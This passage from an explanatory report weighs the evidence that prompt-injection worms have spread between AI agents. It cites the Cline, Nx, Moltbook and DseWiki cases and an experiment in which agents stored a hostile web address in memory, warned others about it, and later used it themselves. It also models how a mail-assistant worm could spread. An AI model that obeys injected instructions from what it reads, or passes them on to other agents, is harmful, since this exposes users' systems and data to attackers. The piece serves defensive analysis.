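None of the live cases provides good evidence that a hijacked agent infected another. The invitation that some agents repeated on Moltbook comes closest.

### Why silence is weak evidence

All three main cases took place on GitHub, where much of the activity is public and outside archives keep copies. The attacker in the Cline case still deleted so much that Bargury had to recover the bug report from an archive and could not recover some of the code. If one company's mail assistant infected another's, investigators would have no public archive to search.

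Victims often don't know about an attack either. Wiz contacted over 50 large organisations after the Nx attack, and the vast majority had not known that it affected them, although the stolen data had been public. On DseWiki, the agents' messages were public for months before outside researchers looked for them. According to 极客公园, OpenAI had known about them for weeks but chose not to disclose them.

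A check soon after an attack can also miss an infection. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes an experiment with 80 agents in eight simulated worlds. Some agents stored a hostile web address in memory, and in one case agents visited it again about 46 hours after the attack. Some agents warned others about the content and later used it themselves.

Companies that do notice an attack may have little duty to report it. Data breach laws generally apply when personal data leaks, so they may not cover an incident in which an agent followed a stranger's instructions but leaked no personal data. And if a company reports only that somebody stole a token, outsiders won't learn that an agent was involved.

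But the lack of public reports is some evidence that there haven't been many cases of one agent infecting another. If each case had a one in ten chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰) after ten cases, but only 0.5% after 50.

### Cheap injections or a worm

Attackers have had little need for a worm so far. The Nx attacker reached thousands of developers through npm, which delivers a package to everyone who requests it, so there was no need to persuade agents to spread it. The Cline attacker seems to have needed only one GitHub issue title. A worm takes more effort, as Papadopoulos and colleagues point out for mind viruses, and each copy gives defenders another chance to notice it.

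Dave Gerry, who runs the security testing company Bugcrowd, told Axios that attacks on agents will become the most common way into companies, because people have given agents access to their most valuable systems. His company would benefit if that happened, and Axios notes that many recent incidents involved agents misbehaving rather than hacking each other. Still, Gerry could be right even if nobody releases a worm, because ordinary injections would be enough.

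In August 2026, Miessler suggested in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that attackers may already be collecting email addresses and waiting until enough people let an AI read their mail. Waiting could make sense because a worm keeps spreading only if its reproduction number, the average number of new infections each infection causes, is above one. Suppose an infected assistant writes to 50 people, and one in ten assistants that read the message becomes infected. If 5% of people have such an assistant, each infection causes 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25 new ones, and the worm dies out. If 40% have one, each infection causes two, and the worm spreads.

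The same attack could therefore fail one year and succeed the next, even if its text stayed the same. Better models would make it less likely to succeed. If only one assistant in 50 obeyed, the reproduction number would be 0.4 even with the 40% in this example. Mail providers could also block a known worm for all their users at once, as they do with spam, though a worm that rewords itself would be harder to filter.
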